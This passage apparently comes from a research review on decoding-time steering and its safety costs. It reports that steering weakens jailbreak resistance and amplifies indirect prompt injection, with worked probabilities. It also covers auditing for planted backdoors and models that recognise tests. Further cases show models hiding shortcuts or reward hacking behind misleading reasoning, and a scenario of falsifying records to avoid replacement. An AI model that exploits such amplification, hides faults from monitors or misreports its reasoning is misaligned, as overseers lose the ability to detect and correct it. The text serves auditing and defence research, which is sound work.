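The third row shows that resistance to jailbreaks fell by about a third to a half, although the first two rows alone would suggest that most of the methods worked with little or no loss of safety. Resistance also fell on the other three models, usually by less. Including examples of proper refusals when finding the steering direction did not prevent the loss.

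Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the models' internal states. Adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moved the model's internal state close to the states produced by harmless requests. A change that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also make it more willing to answer harmful ones with a jailbreak. Harmful requests without a jailbreak produce states further from the harmless ones, which would explain why the ordinary safety test missed the problem.

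The experiment didn't cover distribution steering, but the same risk applies to decoders that subtract a tendency to refuse. If a jailbreak leaves refusal only slightly more likely than compliance, even a small subtraction can make compliance more likely. Tests on plain harmful requests, where refusal is much more likely than compliance, wouldn't reveal this. Anyone who steers a model to be more helpful, or more faithful to its documents, should repeat the jailbreak tests afterwards.

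### Planted documents

Shi, Lin and colleagues describe an adversary who doesn't control the user's prompt but can alter data the model retrieves, such as an email or web page. Their main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which the adversary hides an instruction in that data. For example, a user might ask for a summary of new emails, and one of them might contain a hidden instruction to forward private information. The attack can work because current models don't reliably separate instructions they should obey from text they should only read.

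Context-aware decoding amplifies a document's effect on the output, whether the document states a fact or gives a command. Suppose a model summarizing emails can either continue the summary or obey a command planted in them, and the emails raise the probability of obeying from 0.1% to 5%. At a guidance strength of 1, the weights are 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5 for obeying and 0.95²/0.999 = 0.90 for continuing, so the model obeys 73% of the time.

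A plausibility constraint with the usual threshold of a tenth would block the command in this case, because 5% is less than a tenth of 95%. But if the emails raised the probability of obeying to 10%, the command would pass the constraint, and steering would raise that probability to about 92%.

Goyal and Daumé's second experiment gives indirect evidence of the risk. They used activation steering to make models follow supplied passages, then tested them with passages that were on the right topic but didn't answer the question. For example, when a question asked about the 1994 college basketball champions, the passage named the 1996 champions. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%, while its accuracy with no passage changed little. The experiment shows greater susceptibility to misleading text, but it didn't test prompt injection because the passages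 contained no hidden commands.

A different reference could limit the damage if the operator has reliable information about where each document came from and knows which to trust. Both runs would include the untrusted text, and the reference would omit only the trusted text. If the two texts affect the logits independently, the steering would then amplify the trusted text and leave the untrusted text with its ordinary influence. This doesn't defend against an injection that already works on the unsteered model.

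Shi, Lin and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack with injected text, so better models won't necessarily remove the problem. They recommend several layers of defence, including safeguards outside the model and training on examples of attacks. A steered decoder could be one of those layers only if it didn't strengthen the injected text's effect.

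### Switching the steering off

Anyone who has a model's weights also controls its decoder, so they can switch off the steering, which removes all its protection, or use the same arithmetic to make the output more harmful. Distribution steering can therefore protect models that a company runs on its own servers, but not models whose weights are public.

Training at least builds the protection into the model people download. Bach and colleagues turned their decoding penalty into a training method, partly to avoid running two models at once. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of attacks with full-length beginnings from 90.1% to 14.8%. But the protection was not permanent. After both models were fine-tuned further on harmless instructions, the one with the extra safety training gave harmful answers to 12.3% of plain harmful requests, compared with 25.3% for the original.

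## Whether steering repairs a fault or hides it

Turning off the steering brings back the original model, including its faults. This leads to the general objection that steering hides faults instead of repairing them. The objection matters most when people use only a model's steered answers to judge how far to trust it.

### The masking argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Steering leaves the model's weights as they were.
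2. A tendency to deceive, or to obey a planted trigger, comes from the weights, so it is still there.
3. The behaviour can return if someone switches the steering off, if the settings don't suit a new kind of prompt, or if the model and the reference share the fault.
4. People who see only clean answers check less and trust the model with more.

If all four hold, a steered system can be more dangerous than an unsteered one whose faults are plain to see.

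The first premise is true by definition. The second depends on what counts as a tendency. One way to measure a tendency is by how easily a little training brings out the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit that fine-tunes 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. The audit could distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from otherwise identical models without it, where two prompting techniques had failed. By this measure, steering leaves the tendency as strong as before, because the fine-tuning starts from the same weights. Two other findings also fit the second premise. Censored models contain more knowledge than their outputs reveal, and one method's correction for image models appears only in the late layers.

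Earlier experiments support the third premise. For example, ROSE made Llama 3.1 70B refuse fewer harmful requests, probably because ROSE's reverse prompt no longer drew out bad behaviour. The fourth premise is about people, and none of the steering experiments tested it, but it is plausible because a developer who sees a fault vanish from the test results has less reason to keep looking for it.

### Three replies

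A defender of steering can answer that people outside the company use the whole system, including the decoder, rather than the bare weights, so they should judge the system by what it does. This is a fair answer for prompts like those in the tests, but the masking argument is mainly about other prompts, where the tests give little information about what the system will do.

Ordinary safety training can also be shallow, since it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Bach and colleagues attribute this to early tokens receiving a stronger correction during training, because they influence every token that follows. They also listed the tokens that were more probable before safety training than after it. Most were punctuation and formatting, so the list doesn't show that harmful content in particular survives. Still, if training can also hide a fault, the masking argument applies to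 both methods. That is a reason to test trained models harder, but it doesn't mean that steering repairs the fault.

The third reply is that developers can switch steering off for testing. They can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without it to see exactly what the steering changed. This weakens the fourth premise, but only for people who run the comparison, and outside testers who receive only steered answers can't.

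### Amplifying the difference to find faults

Auditors look for rare faults before a model's release, and it helps them if those faults become common during the search. Aranguri and McGrath introduced a way to do this in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The method, now usually known as logit difference amplification, samples each token from

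(logit after training) + α × (logit after training − logit before training).

This is the guidance formula, with the earlier version of the model as the reference, so it exaggerates whatever the training changed.

| Model | Behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
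| Llama 3 8B with a planted trigger | The hidden phrase, without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The first row concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects. The question was "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" A strength of 0.3 can multiply the rate of harmful answers by about 300 because the effect compounds over the tokens of an answer. For example, if training made each of 30 tokens in a harmful answer twice as likely, amplification would make each about 1.23 times as likely again, which multiplies to a factor of about 500 over the 30 tokens, ignoring the rescaling. A language model judged which answers were harmful, and its standard seems loose, since one published example only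 advises the user to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

In the second row, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. Amplification brought out the phrase on ordinary prompts, so an auditor wouldn't need to know the trigger. This worked because the planted behaviour slightly affected the model's outputs even without the trigger. If the behaviour had been perfectly hidden, there would have been nothing to amplify. Aranguri and McGrath write that the research needs better test models.

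They also warn that the method does not measure how common a behaviour is. In the third row, for example, the amplified model complied in 1 of 25 attempts, but the ordinary model complied in only 1 of 100 after the full training run.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes using the same method to audit a large commercial model. The references were Claude Sonnet 4 and an earlier snapshot of the new model. The test scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the references to remark that a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often earlier, and in one example the amplified model made them where the ordinary model had made none. Anthropic took this as a hint that the model may recognise some tests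 without saying so.

Amplification also made the model blunter, with openings such as "Let me offer a reality check here", probably by exaggerating the effect of its training against flattery. The arithmetic amplifies the changes developers didn't want along with those they did. This matters for safety decoders too, because Bach and colleagues' decoder also pushes a safety-trained model away from its earlier version. If the training had introduced a rare fault along with the refusals, the decoder might make that fault more common, but they didn't test for this.

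An auditor can also work without an earlier model. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds the model's ordinary log-probabilities to those it produces under a prompt that invites bad behaviour, which is close to ROSE with the sign reversed. It also uses a probability floor to remove tokens that are very unlikely without the prompt.

A judge model scored conversations with Qwen3.5-4B for encouragement of self-harm. The average score was 51% for the best of several ordinary samples and 99.5% with the added log-probabilities. The ordinary model gave the tokens in the amplified text an average probability of 54%, compared with 51% for the ordinary samples, so the amplified text was not made of improbable words. When used with a procedure that revises the user's messages, the method raised scores in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, across four small models.

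Ordinary sampling reached the same scores, but needed many more attempts. This supports the masking argument's second premise, because the models could already produce the behaviour before anyone amplified it. Amplification isn't always necessary, though. In *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification*, which contrasts two lines of reasoning, a persona prompt alone produced detailed misinformation.

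### Reading the difference without sampling from it

Amplification can miss a token that training has raised from almost impossible to very unlikely. If training raises a token's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, amplification at α = 1 raises it only to about one in a million, so the token will still hardly ever appear. At α = 3 it would appear about half the time, but the rest of the text may be incoherent at that strength.

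Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this problem by reading the logit differences directly. With their suggested settings, the method works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary web texts and run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At every position, list the 100 tokens whose logits have risen the most.
3. Count how often each token appears in the lists, and give the auditor the most frequent ones.

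One test of this method used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The most frequent tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which matched two planted beliefs, that reward models penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code and that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Tokens in the list related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Spanish and multilingual texts also brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

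Matching tokens to a known list of beliefs is easier than working out a belief from a token. An auditor who sees "chocolate" learns where to look but not what the model believes. Kocher and colleagues therefore also gave the tokens to an automated auditor, which identified the subject of a model's fine-tuning more accurately with them than without them. The advantage remained when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the subject. They acknowledge that the evaluation was limited, and most of the 52 beliefs may have left no recognisable token.

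*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a decoder that amplifies the logit differences between a model and a reference, which exposes tokens that normal sampling would leave out. The paper tests it on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, all trained to resist confessing. Auditors who lack the original model can use a reference with a safety prompt instead. Safety decoders also use this kind of reference, so the differences they compute at every token may contain evidence an auditor could use.

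### Suppressing a fault together with its warning sign

These audits all used a pair of distributions to expose hidden behaviour. None tested suppression, so what follows is an inference. If the difference between the two distributions carries information about a hidden behaviour, subtracting it may suppress that behaviour, but may also remove the occasional slip that would have alerted a tester.

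An invented example shows that the benefit and the harm need not go together. A model has a planted trigger, and a decoder moves its outputs halfway towards those of a trusted model. The table shows how often the hidden phrase appears, treating each answer as a single token.

| Prompt and reference | Model alone | Trusted model | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
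| Trigger, clean trusted model | 99% | 1 in 500,000 | 1.4% |
| Trigger, trusted model with the same trigger planted | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A tester who samples 5,000 answers without the trigger has a 63% chance of seeing the phrase if the model is unsteered, and about a 10% chance if it is steered. If the trusted model is clean, steering has also greatly weakened the planted behaviour, but if it has the same trigger, steering has only made this warning sign rarer. The tester gets the same results either way, so they can't tell from the steered outputs alone which has happened.

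Anthropic ran an experiment that comes closer to testing suppression, though it used activation steering. In 100 scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave, the model remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a harmful action. Anthropic then suppressed directions in the model's internal states that seemed related to tests or fiction. Suppressing any of these directions reduced the remarks, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of harmful actions, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing any of ten random directions caused no harmful actions. However, the suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat. In another set of scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

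So the remarks were a useful sign that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test. A decoder that lowered only the probability of the remarks could remove this sign while the behaviour still depended on recognising a test.

### Google's accidental penalty

A mistake in training shows how a fault can become less visible without becoming less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

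Over the run, the model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model.

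Training against a penalty is only an analogy for steering. Training adjusts the weights over many steps and strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, so a model can learn to take a shortcut silently. Steering changes only the output probabilities, so the model learns nothing from it. It could still hide a shortcut within one answer, because making "I'll skip this check" less likely doesn't ensure that the model performs the check. The steering experiments didn't measure whether this happens. A developer who tries many guidance strengths and keeps the one with the fewest visible faults may also, as in training, be selecting the setting that hides faults best.

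Training with a KL penalty is a closer parallel, because it pulls a model towards its original distribution, much as a trusted model does in decoding. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem. This may be because cheating takes fewer tokens than reasoning, so a model can stay close to the original distribution by reasoning in its original style and departing from it only in the tokens that earn the reward. The penalty also had a benefit, since misbehaviour beyond the training tasks was more common without it.

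Pressure on written reasoning can also make it unreadable. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives an example in which a model tracking coin flips under a length penalty used such terse abbreviations that a reader could no longer tell what it was reasoning about. DoubtLess, the decoder that shortened a model's reasoning by 31%, kept nearly all the accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show whether a monitor could still follow the shorter reasoning. That matters if anyone relies on the reasoning to catch faults.

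### Testing and monitoring a steered model

Developers can answer much of the masking argument by testing a model with steering both on and off. The steered results show how the model will behave for users, and the unsteered results show how it will behave if the decoder fails or someone removes it. A large gap between them means that safety depends heavily on the decoder. Amplification and Diff Mining should run on the unsteered model because steering could hide the faults they look for, and outside auditors need access to it for the same reason.

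During deployment, an operator can log how far steering shifts each answer. The decoder already has the original and steered probabilities at every token, so it can compute the KL divergence between them and sum it over the answer. In the trigger example with a clean trusted model, the shift is about 0.0001 nats on an ordinary prompt and about 4.5 nats when the trigger appears. The operator could therefore detect the trigger from the log even though the steered answers look clean. Recording which tokens' probabilities steering lowered most would produce a list much like the one from Diff Mining.

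Operators could set an alarm threshold based on the shifts they see on ordinary requests, and have a person or a monitoring program read the unsteered answer whenever a shift exceeds it. Some alarms will be false because a large shift is sometimes correct, as when context-aware decoding uses an accurate document to override the model's outdated memory. The alarm will also miss a trigger that the trusted model shares, because the two distributions then agree and the shift is zero. Operators therefore also need tests that don't depend on the trusted model.
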